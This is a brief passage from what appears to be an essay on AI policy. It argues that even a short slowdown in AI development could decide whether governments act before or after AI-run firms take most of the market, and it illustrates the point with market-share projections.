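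If AI developers slowed down, other companies would still be under pressure to hand more decisions to the models they already had, because their competitors could do so. But the slowdown could delay models that make this much more profitable. If AI-run firms grow by 50 percent a year relative to other firms, they have about 36 percent of the market after four years and about 56 percent after six. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain could therefore determine whether governments act before or after AI-run firms have most of the market.
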